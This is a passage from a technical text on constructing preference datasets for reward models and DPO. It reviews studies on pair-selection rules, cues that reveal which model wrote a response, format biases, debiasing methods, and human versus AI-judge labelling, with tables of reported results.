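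| DRTS | One that is probably good and one that is probably bad | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the widest gap on optimistic assumptions | 2 |

DRTS draws a plausible score for each response from the reward model's predictions and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper estimate and the other's lower estimate. Melikidze and colleagues report that these two rules gave the best results overall, both for DPO policies and for reward models tested on RewardBench 2, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

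The success of wide gaps here seems to contradict AIR. One difference is that DRTS and DeltaUCB select pairs by predicted gap, and the predictions are sometimes wrong, so the selected pairs probably include many moderate gaps, whereas AIR's wide-gap dataset contained only wide ones. Poor responses are also worth including in reward model training because best-of-N sampling fails if a poor response gets the top score.

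DeltaQwen, a rule that Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, always labels the larger model's response as the preferred one. Melikidze and colleagues found that it performed well only for DPO, so DPO results alone are not enough to judge preference data. The likely reason for the difference is that a reward model can fit every label by recognizing which model wrote the response, while a DPO policy still benefits from imitating good responses.

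Builders can also choose pairs by how difficult they are for the reward model. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model that generates its judgments as text. After a first round of training on 50,000 pairs, the model judges further pairs eight times each, and *RightDiff* uses 5,000 that it got right between two and six times for reinforcement learning. This excludes pairs that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and some of the latter may be mislabelled. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for the use of software tools, instead balances weak and strong preferences so that the training data covers the whole range of preference strength.

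### PILAF

PILAF is a rule for collecting new pairs partway through training. It needs the current policy, the policy's starting checkpoint and the constant $\beta$ from DPO. Let $h$ be the current policy's logits, the numbers from which it computes the probability of each next token, and let $h_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting checkpoint's logits. PILAF takes three steps for each prompt.

1. With probability one half, sample both responses from the current policy.
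2. Otherwise, sample one response with the logits $(1+\beta)h - \beta h_{\text{ref}}$ and the other with $(1-\beta)h + \beta h_{\text{ref}}$.
3. Have a labeller compare the two responses, and train on the result.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the first set of logits in step 2 amplifies training's changes by 10%, and the second undoes 10% of them. The pairs therefore test whether the policy is moving in a good direction.

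Feng and colleagues justify the rule by comparing DPO's loss with the true objective. The loss corrects the model's error in predicting a gap less when the gap is large, because the sigmoid curve is flatter there. The exact version of PILAF compensates by sampling pairs with a predicted gap $d$ more often, in proportion to $1/[\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)]$. A pair with a predicted gap of 2 becomes about 2.4 times as frequent, relative to a tie, as it is under ordinary sampling. To a first approximation, each training step then improves the true objective as fast as possible.

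The PILAF paper tests its method by training Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, with a Skywork reward model as the labeller. The table shows the results after a second round of data collection. The last column is the score minus 0.1 times the distance.

| How the two responses were sampled | Reward score | Distance from starting policy | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
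| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels, though generating each pair takes 50% more compute than ordinary sampling. When Feng and colleagues collected new pairs at every training step, the combined result was −6.42 with PILAF and −7.11 with ordinary sampling, mostly because the policy trained with PILAF stayed closer to its starting point.

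The best-and-worst method was at a disadvantage here because it picked responses by the policy's own implicit reward rather than a judge's scores. The Skywork model both supplied the labels and measured the outcome. Feng and colleagues derive a version of PILAF for PPO, but these experiments use DPO and do not show whether PILAF's pairs would produce a more accurate explicit reward model.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

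If two responses to the same prompt are too alike, a builder can compare responses to different prompts instead. Sun and colleagues sample responses as usual, then draw two at random from the whole dataset, each with its own prompt, and have the labeller decide which is better. The Bradley-Terry loss can be used unchanged on these pairs.

They prove that for bell-shaped distributions of quality, pairing responses to different prompts makes the average gap at least as large, and the labels at least as accurate, as pairing responses to the same prompt. This is because average quality differs between prompts, which adds to the variation between responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, 67.5% of the labels for random pairs were correct. If the prompts' averages vary as much as the responses within a prompt, that share rises to 72.5%.

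The experiments used 40,000 labelled pairs, responses from six language models, and two sets of prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Sun and colleagues' charts show better best-of-N results with cross-prompt pairs than with ordinary random pairs. The gain was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. When the best and worst responses to a prompt were already paired, cross-prompt comparison helped little but did no evident harm. Best-of-N selection compares responses to a single prompt, so what the reward models learned across prompts transferred to comparisons within one prompt.

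It is less clear that people could supply the labels. They may not answer consistently when asked whether a poem is better as a poem than a proof is as a proof. The simulated labeller always produced a label because it only had to compare two scores. But if it was trained on same-prompt pairs, as reward models usually are, its training did not determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

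### Similarity as a measure of information

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, propose measuring the information content of a response pair without quality scores. A small language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Shen and colleagues call a pair "high information" if its similarity is below 0.8.

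HH-RLHF, whose responses come from related models, has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena data also has more similar pairs than dissimilar ones, even though its responses come from a much wider range of models. Using more models evidently does not guarantee that the two responses in a pair will differ strongly.

To test the measure, Shen and colleagues trained explicit reward models on high-information pairs and on random samples of the same size. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, was often more accurate on held-out pairs when trained on the high-information pairs. The choice of training pairs made little difference for models with 1 billion or 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may be too crude for larger models, or that how informative a pair is depends on the model that learns from it.

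Similarity of meaning is also a weak indicator of the gap in quality between two responses. Code-Preference-Pairs, from the forty-dataset comparison, pairs working programs with copies that contain a deliberate bug. The measure would probably rate these pairs as low in information, although the label reliably identifies the program without the bug, which is the difference that matters.

### More writers for the same kind of pair

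The closest evidence on the number of models that write the responses comes from DPO, since none of these experiments trains explicit reward models on a fixed number of pairs while varying only the number of writers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) builds pairs without a judge by always choosing the response from the stronger of two models. It compares a single pair of writers with a larger set ranked by benchmark scores. Three of the four trained models had a higher average result with the larger set than with the average single pair.

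It tests the explanation that each pair of models introduces its own bias and that using a variety of pairs dilutes these biases. In the earlier example, the strong model used bulleted lists in 60% of its responses and the weak model in 20%. If half the response pairs came from two other models with the opposite habits, lists would appear in 40% of both the chosen and the rejected responses and would add nothing to the score. A habit common to most strong models would not cancel out.

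Sampling more responses from one model helps less. *DCRM* (2025), another study of preference optimization, chose pairs from five or eight responses by the same model. The larger pool raised the trained model's main benchmark score only from 22.4 to 23.4. *DCRM* suggests that using a single model limits how varied the responses can be.

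## Cues that reveal which model wrote a response

An easy way to build preference pairs is to take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The two responses then differ in all the ways the models do, including word choice and formatting. A feature of wording, format or length that reveals which model wrote a response is called a *provenance cue*. If one model writes most of the chosen responses, a reward model can predict the labels by recognizing that model's output, so training does less to teach it what makes an answer good.

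### A cue against a judgment of quality

Suppose models A and B each answer every prompt, and A's answer wins 80% of the time. A reward model that can only recognize the writer does best by scoring A's answers $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ above B's. Its average loss is then

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.50.$$

Another reward model ignores which model wrote each response and judges quality, but it is right in only 75% of pairs, and its best possible loss is 0.56. If training could produce only one of these two reward models, it would produce the one that relies on the cue.

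A real reward model can learn both the cue and the quality judgment. If their errors are independent, a model that adds the two reaches a loss of 0.42. But the cue has the larger weight (1.39 against 1.10), so the combined model ranks a pair by the cue whenever the two conflict. The table shows how often each reward model would rank a pair correctly.

| Test pairs | Cue only | Quality only | Both |
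|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, where A wins 80% of the time (as in training) | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| A against B, where each wins half the time | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Both responses from the same writer | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The cue-only reward model and the one that also scores quality both get 80% of held-out pairs from the same dataset right, so those pairs would not expose the problem. Best-of-N sampling, where every candidate comes from the same language model, would show a large difference between the two.

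The more reliable the cue, the less a model can lower its loss by learning anything else. In the example, learning to judge quality as well as recognizing the writer lowers the loss by 0.085. If A won 99% of the time, it would lower the loss by only 0.005. If the dataset builder labels A's answers as chosen without looking at them, A always wins, and the formula that Pukdee and colleagues derived for the ideal score reduces to how much more likely A is than B to write the response. That score may still contain some information about quality, since a strong model writes correct answers more often, but it also reflects every other habit that separates the two models.

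### How recognizable the writers are

This matters only if a language model can tell which model wrote a response, and it can. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses each from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the choice was between only two of the models, accuracy was at least 97% for every pair.

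They then altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier saw | Correct writer named |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

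Formatting alone reveals a lot about which model wrote a response, but removing it does little to hide the source. Classifiers still recognized four smaller models 91.4% of the time when the models were told to use plain text, and 93.0% of the time when they had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words. Equalizing length and removing bulleted lists therefore eliminates only the most visible part of the cue. The classifiers also worked on unfamiliar prompts. One trained on responses to the synthetic UltraChat prompts identified the source of 92.4% of responses to WildChat prompts.

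Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 63% to 86% for pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It fell to 50% to 60% when one model produced the responses using two different sampling methods, so ordinary changes in sampling leave few cues for a reward model to recognize.

Fine-tuning can also transfer the cue from one model to another. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier distinguished the two copies' responses with 98.9% accuracy. A reward model that has learned to favour one model's wording may therefore favour any policy fine-tuned on that model's output.

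These classifiers learned from the names of the models that wrote the responses, whereas a reward model learns from preference labels. If the same model always wins, the preference labels contain the same information as the names, but if it wins only 80% of the time, they are a noisy version of the names. The experiments show that the cue is available, but they don't measure how heavily reward models rely on it.

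### Safety pairs from one model or from several

The most detailed test of mixing responses from different models uses DPO, so it is indirect evidence about reward models. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on example answers that included safety data. It then trained them with DPO on preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, varying only the source of the pairs.

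To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the response got a 5, the most harmful rating. The averages below are over all six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's human-preferred response | The policy's own | 57% | 64% | 68% |
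| A larger model's | The policy's own | 55% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's | The policy's own | 54% | 56% | 66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 26% | 40% |
| The dataset's human-preferred response | The dataset's rejected response | 26% | 27% | 41% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| Best of the policy's own | Worst of the policy's own | 14% | 16% | 29% |

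A reward model picked the best and worst responses mentioned in the table. For all six models, attack success was lowest with pairs in which the policy wrote both responses.

Wang and colleagues blame superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses with hardly any overlap. When the policy wrote both, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, moderately separable pairs produced the safest policies. This makes sense because pairs that no classifier can separate may have labels close to random.

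They also tried to find the cue, using pairs that matched the human-preferred response with the policy's own. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time without controls, 49% after matching the average lengths of the two sides, 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt, and 60% after removing stray formatting marks. With 100 test requests, differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful, and even the 9-point increase could be chance. None of the three controls solved the problem, as the classifier experiments would lead one to expect, because a writer remains recognizable without those features.

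Another explanation doesn't involve cues. In the three worst datasets, nobody checked that the chosen response was better than the policy's own. Humans had only compared the chosen response in PKU-SafeRLHF with the original rejected one. If the policy had already refused a harmful request properly, DPO would have trained it away from the refusal. The first and fifth rows of the table use the same chosen responses, but replacing the original rejected responses with the policy's own raised attack success from 26% to 57%. That replacement introduced a difference between writers, but it also removed the human check on the label and made DPO lower the probability of the policy's own responses in every pair. He et al. saw the same kind of damage when the off-policy response was always the chosen one.

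In the rows where a reward model judged all the responses, so that no labels went unchecked, a single writer has a much smaller advantage. Average attack success is 14% for the policy's own pairs and 22% for the eleven-model pool. The order reverses on a cruder measure that looks for stock refusal phrases, with 54% for the policy's own pairs and 36% for the pool. That measure probably misses many refusals, since one of the safe responses that Wang and colleagues print declines the request without an apology or an "I can't". Still, the evidence against a mixed pool with checked labels is far weaker than the evidence against always choosing another model's response.

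The team repeated the comparison with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and five general tests. For any one policy, the choice of pairs changed the average score by at most about two points, but scores on single tests varied more. When Mistral 7B v0.3 was trained on pairs in which GPT-4o's responses were chosen over its own, it had its best score on TruthfulQA (50%, against a low of 38% with other pairs) and its worst on MMLU, a test of knowledge (37%, against a high of 47%). The similar averages therefore don't show that writer cues are harmless outside safety.

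### How few pairs it takes

Direct evidence on format cues comes from explicit reward models. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example that contained bold text or lists from a set of about 72,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the chosen one used bold text or a list. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs for each format, on which an unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

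| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A hundred pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, partly because of the experiment's design. Whatever the two responses share drops out of the loss, so the training signal in these pairs came entirely from the format. The rest of the dataset contained no formatted responses, so it had no examples of a formatted answer losing. An ordinary dataset would counteract the bias more, but a builder can't assume that a small biased subset is harmless because the other 99% of the data is clean.

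Natural imbalances are milder. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data. When only one of the two responses used a structure such as a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. (They describe the labels as human preferences, although part of the Skywork collection has labels from AI systems.)

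They then tested four reward models trained on this data with pairs that isolate one feature at a time. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions therefore carry the rewriting model's style, so authorship can't serve as a cue in the test. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. For structure, they disagreed on only about 15%, because the judges favored structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so a strong preference for a format is not always a mistake. Across all five features, which also included length and flattery, the presence of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with the judges' choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

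Even an imbalance as small as 54.4% could matter. If a reward model learned exactly this imbalance, jargon would add $\ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18$ to a response's score, and the one with jargon would win every comparison between two otherwise equal responses, rather than 54.4% of them. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both exploit such small advantages, which can decide many comparisons among a policy's own samples because these are often close in quality.

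A cue can also be a single sentence. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly prefers August 2 to July 4, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switches to the wrong answer when the correct one ends with a warning that it may be misleading and the wrong one ends with an assurance that it is helpful and safe. A person might also hesitate over an answer with such a warning, but would be unlikely to trust the other answer because of its assurance.

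### Taking both responses from one model

The most obvious remedy is to sample both responses in each pair from the same model. Any marks that the model leaves on all its responses then appear in both and cancel out of the loss. Cues that vary between samples, such as length, remain, and the labeller still has to judge the responses on their merits.

Both responses in a pair also have to be sampled under the same conditions. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model write both responses but gave it opposing instructions, such as to be a helpful assistant for the chosen response and a helpless one for the rejected response. They compared this with *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal representations to push its responses gently towards or away from a quality such as honesty. They trained models with DPO on each kind of pair and measured how often the trained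 models beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for response length.

| Model | Before DPO | Opposing instructions | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 5.6% | 5.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |

When opposing instructions produced the training pairs, the models being trained ranked 99% of them correctly by step 150, yet their responses hardly improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial signs, such as an excess of polite phrases. The result would look much the same if the pairs were too easy, since a deliberately unhelpful answer really is worse and models learn little from ranking it last. Steering also produces the two responses under different conditions and always labels the same side as chosen, but its pairs worked. A consistent difference between the two sides therefore does not always ruin the data, and it does the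 most damage when it is so obvious that the models can rank the pairs without learning anything else.

Using a single writer can limit how well a reward model generalizes. In one of the Pythia experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on the policy's responses did barely better than guessing on other models' responses. A builder can partly avoid this problem by using many writers but pairing each response with another from the same writer. The writer's identity then can't predict the label in any pair, and the dataset still covers many styles. None of the experiments here compares this arrangement with ordinary mixed pairs while keeping the labeller and number of pairs the same.

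### Putting the attractive style on the rejected side

Another remedy keeps the mixed pairs and adds pairs in which the cue favors the worse response. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 such pairs in *OffsetBias*, using two methods.

In the first method, GPT-4 turned an instruction into a similar but different one and answered the new version. This fluent but off-target answer became the rejected response. The chosen response was a correct answer to the original instruction, either from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, or from an existing dataset. This method produced 3,062 pairs. For the other 5,442, the rejected response was an answer that GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part, and the chosen response was a sound answer from an existing dataset.

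The team discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge model trained on ordinary preference data got right. This filter and checks on whether the bad responses were really bad removed about 60% of the generated pairs. In the remaining pairs, the existing cues are misleading.

Adding the pairs to 268,000 ordinary ones improved a judge model on every reported benchmark category. The pairs were also used to retrain an explicit reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which was then merged with the original to preserve its existing abilities. The merged model did much better on the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench and somewhat better on safety and reasoning.

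Park and colleagues added too few pairs to cancel a strong cue through numbers alone. In the example with models A and B, it would take 60 reversed pairs for every 100 ordinary ones to reduce A's win rate to 50%. They added about 3 per 100, which would lower A's lead in score from 1.39 to about 1.24. If the pairs help more than that, they probably do so by rewarding the model for detecting errors, which also helps it predict the ordinary labels.

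The method also corrects only the cues that the new pairs oppose. Zhang and colleagues compared the merged reward model with the original on pairs that differed only in format, where 50% is neutral.

| Format | Original reward model | After OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Affirmative opening | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The preference for bold text shrank, but the preference for lists grew, and a mild preference for affirmative openings turned into a stronger dislike of them. OffsetBias also creates a new cue, because all its rejected responses come from GPT-4 or Claude. A reward model trained only on these pairs could learn to always reject the more polished writing.

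Bharadwaj and colleagues target one feature at a time. They select pairs in which neither response has the feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tune the reward model on these new pairs mixed with ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected them. Builders should therefore compare a reward model's preference for a feature with people's before correcting it. Here, too, GPT-4o's wording appears only in the rejected response of each new pair.

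### Swapping responses between prompts

Correcting cues one by one requires knowing what they are. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a causal argument to try to remove them all at once. They divide the influences on a label into how well a response serves its prompt and *artifacts*, which depend only on the responses and would be the same under any prompt. If the two always occur together in the training data, more of the same data cannot show which one caused the labels. To break this connection, they pair responses with prompts they were not written for.

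For each training pair, they draw two other pairs at random from the dataset. This gives six responses, two for the current prompt and four for other prompts, from which they can form 14 new comparisons by two rules:

- A response written for the current prompt beats any response written for another prompt (8 comparisons).
- Two responses written for other prompts tie (6 comparisons).

In the example with models A and B, A's answers win 80% of the original comparisons with B's. With all 14 new comparisons included, and a tie counted as half a win for each side, that falls to 53%. The new comparisons also weaken the link between winning and length, bold text or any other artifact, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

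Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim to prove that training on this data removes the influence of artifacts altogether. That is too strong, because the original pairs stay in the dataset and the cue still predicts their labels. A flexible reward model could give very low scores to all off-topic responses, whichever model wrote them, and still score A's on-topic answers above B's. That would satisfy both rules and fit the original pairs as well as before. The new comparisons make the cue less useful as a general rule, but experiments are needed to test whether the reward model stops using it.

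Two models based on Gemma 2 9B were trained, one on Preference 700K alone and one with the new comparisons added. Both were pairwise models, which read two responses together and predict which is better, so the results may not carry over fully to models that score one response at a time. To save computing power, the second model's training data included only half of the new comparisons, filtered to those that the first model predicted poorly, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

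| RewardBench category | Original data | With swapped responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The largest gain was on the difficult chat comparisons, where the worse answer often has an attractive style. Reasoning got worse, perhaps because the new comparisons only train the model to tell whether a solution belongs to its problem, which is much easier than telling whether the solution is correct.

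The effect on selected responses was larger. When the original model picked the best of 64 responses, its picks won 40.5% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 2,992 characters. The new model's picks won 62.8% and averaged 1,770 characters. In another test, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. The reward model trained with swapped responses was less likely to select responses with that phrase, which shows that the method can weaken a cue that no one has specified in advance.

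It is less clear how much of the overall gain comes from such unknown cues. The team also tested ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality. DPO policies trained with the original model's labels won 33.5% of length-corrected comparisons, against 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with the swapped responses. Correcting for length alone achieved more than three quarters of the improvement. On MT-Bench, another chat test, ODIN did slightly better (8.39 against 8.31).

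Based on this argument, a builder can also run a simple check on any preference dataset by training a reward model on it, replacing the prompts of some held-out pairs with unrelated ones, and measuring how often the model still prefers the chosen response. A result far above 50% means the model can predict many labels without the original prompt. Some of that may be legitimate, since garbled text is bad under any prompt, so the builder also needs to look at the examples.

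### When strong-against-weak pairs work

Pairs in which the stronger model's response is always preferred can still improve a policy. In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed the *delta learning hypothesis*, which holds that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is as good as its own. Their rule DeltaQwen, which always prefers the larger Qwen model's response, worked well for DPO but not for explicit reward models, which can fit its labels by recognizing which model wrote each response.

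The failures in *More is Less* also came from DPO, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that the policy itself wrote the rejected responses in the failed safety datasets, so DPO kept lowering the probability of the policy's own responses, including any good ones. In DeltaQwen's pairs, both responses come from other models, and the policy can learn from the difference between the weaker and the stronger one without losing what it already does well.

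The two models that wrote the responses also belong to the same family. They probably share many habits of wording, so more of the difference between their responses comes from ability. In the classifier experiments, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were harder to tell apart than models from different companies, although a very small model may be easier to identify.

The rule of preferring the stronger model's response works only if that model is better at the task. Model size predicts fairly well which model will solve a mathematics problem, but poorly which will refuse a dangerous request. On safety prompts, labeling responses by which model wrote them may therefore teach the wrong preference, even if the responses contain no cues to their source.

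## Labels from people and labels from AI judges

A person or an AI judge has to compare the responses in a preference dataset, unless the dataset builder always marks the stronger model's response as preferred or an automatic check can decide which is better. People are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. AI judges are cheaper and more consistent, but they can make the same mistake repeatedly, and a reward model learns a repeated mistake as readily as a real preference.

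The most detailed evidence on combining human and AI labels comes from the second Skywork series of reward models. It suggests that human labels matter a great deal, but the people who supplied them could use AI tools, so the comparison doesn't fully separate human judgment from AI assistance.

### How people label a pair

Developers usually buy human labels from a vendor, after agreeing with the vendor on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches and says a small one costs about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer will probably throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones.

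Few public datasets come with a full account of how people labelled them, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides one for an NVIDIA dataset. The vendor, Scale AI, assigned each pair to three to five annotators, who worked in three steps.

1. Rate each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
2. Choose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". There is no option for a tie, because the team wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid.
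3. Write a justification for the choice.

The team coded the annotators' choices for each pair from −3 to 3 and averaged the three closest. If those three spanned more than two points, it discarded the pair. For example, the three closest of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The team also discarded another 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

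The annotators' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 before this processing and 0.88 after it. Much of that rise was inevitable because the team removed the outlying choices and then the disputed pairs. The 0.88 applies only to the pairs that remained, so 0.49 is a better estimate of how well people agree about an arbitrary pair of responses.

Comparisons can reveal differences that ratings don't capture. The annotators preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating. But comparisons are not necessarily better training data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on both kinds of label for the same responses, and tested them on RewardBench.

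| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with each pair's loss multiplied by the strength of preference (1 to 3) | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

The usual practice of keeping only the direction of a preference did worst, so the strength probably contains useful information. Gaps of a point or two on one benchmark are weak evidence, but annotators have already recorded the strength, so using it requires no further annotation.

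### How an AI judge labels a pair

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with the first use of AI labels in reward model training, in their 2022 work on Constitutional AI. A language model compared responses according to written principles to produce the harmlessness labels, while people still provided the helpfulness labels. A year later, Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and found that human raters liked the resulting policies about equally well. That result concerns policies on a few tasks such as summarization, so it provides little evidence about how well a reward model transfers.

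Today, the judge's prompt typically contains the conversation, the two responses under neutral names, and a guideline. The judge writes a short analysis and then names the better response. (For their DPO data, He and colleagues got better results from a judge that scored one response at a time, without guidelines.) To guard against unreliable verdicts, builders commonly change the order of the responses and take several votes.

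The order in which two responses are shown matters because many judges favour one position over the other. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude ranged from 25% to 75%. Their own annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Some of that small gap may exist because stronger models happened to write more of the second responses.

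Suppose a judge picks the first response in 30% of pairs regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly. If the builder always shows model A's response first, A wins all of that 30%, and the reward model learns to favour A's habits. If the builder shuffles the order and the two models' responses are equally good on average, half of the verdicts in that 30% are wrong, which is 15% of all labels, but the errors no longer favour either model. The builder can also have each pair judged twice, with the order swapped the second time, and discard the affected pairs, since their two verdicts contradict each other. This doubles the number of judgments.

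Repeated votes help only with errors that vary from one vote to the next. If each vote has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if an AI judge is wrong in 30% of pairs because it always prefers the longer response, the majority of its five votes is still wrong in 30% of pairs. Adding votes from other models helps to the extent that their biases differ.

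### Correct verdicts for poor reasons

An AI judge can also pick the right response without identifying what is wrong with the other one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using HelpSteer3, whose human annotators also wrote critiques of the responses. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether critiques from several AI judges matched the human ones. Even when the verdict was right, the critique did not match 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters.

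A judge with only two possible verdicts can easily be right by luck or because of an irrelevant preference. In mathematics, where a model can rarely guess the answer, the team found that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

The failure rates are rough, partly because some of the mismatched critiques may have been valid points that the human annotator overlooked. Gemini also made errors in the matching. On 49 critiques that the team checked by hand, its comparison was right for 80% to 94%, depending on how it measured the match.

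A correct label given for a poor reason does no harm in its own pair, but the same reason can lead to wrong labels in other pairs. In one of the team's examples, a judge prefers an account of the French Revolution for its better structure, while the human critique points to historical inaccuracies in the other account. If the better-structured account in another pair is the inaccurate one, the same judge will probably label that pair wrongly.

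Human annotators make systematic errors as well as random ones. Lambert lists several biases they share, including a preference for long answers, certain formats, appealing openings and agreement with the user's opinions. Hiring more annotators doesn't remove these biases, just as collecting more votes from one AI judge doesn't remove its biases. People also miss factual errors that a search engine or a working program would expose.

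### Preference leakage

AI judges are also biased towards responses from models trained on their own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained "student" models to imitate each set of answers, then had the original three models judge the students against one another.

Their leakage score uses two students, each of which imitated the answers of a different judge. For each student, it measures how far the win rate from the related judge exceeds the average of the win rates from both judges, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its related judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

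For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern. The score measures only how much two judges differ, so GPT-4o and Llama could share a bias and still score about zero.

The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The students in these tests were based on Mistral, and the judges were GPT and Gemini models.

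| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

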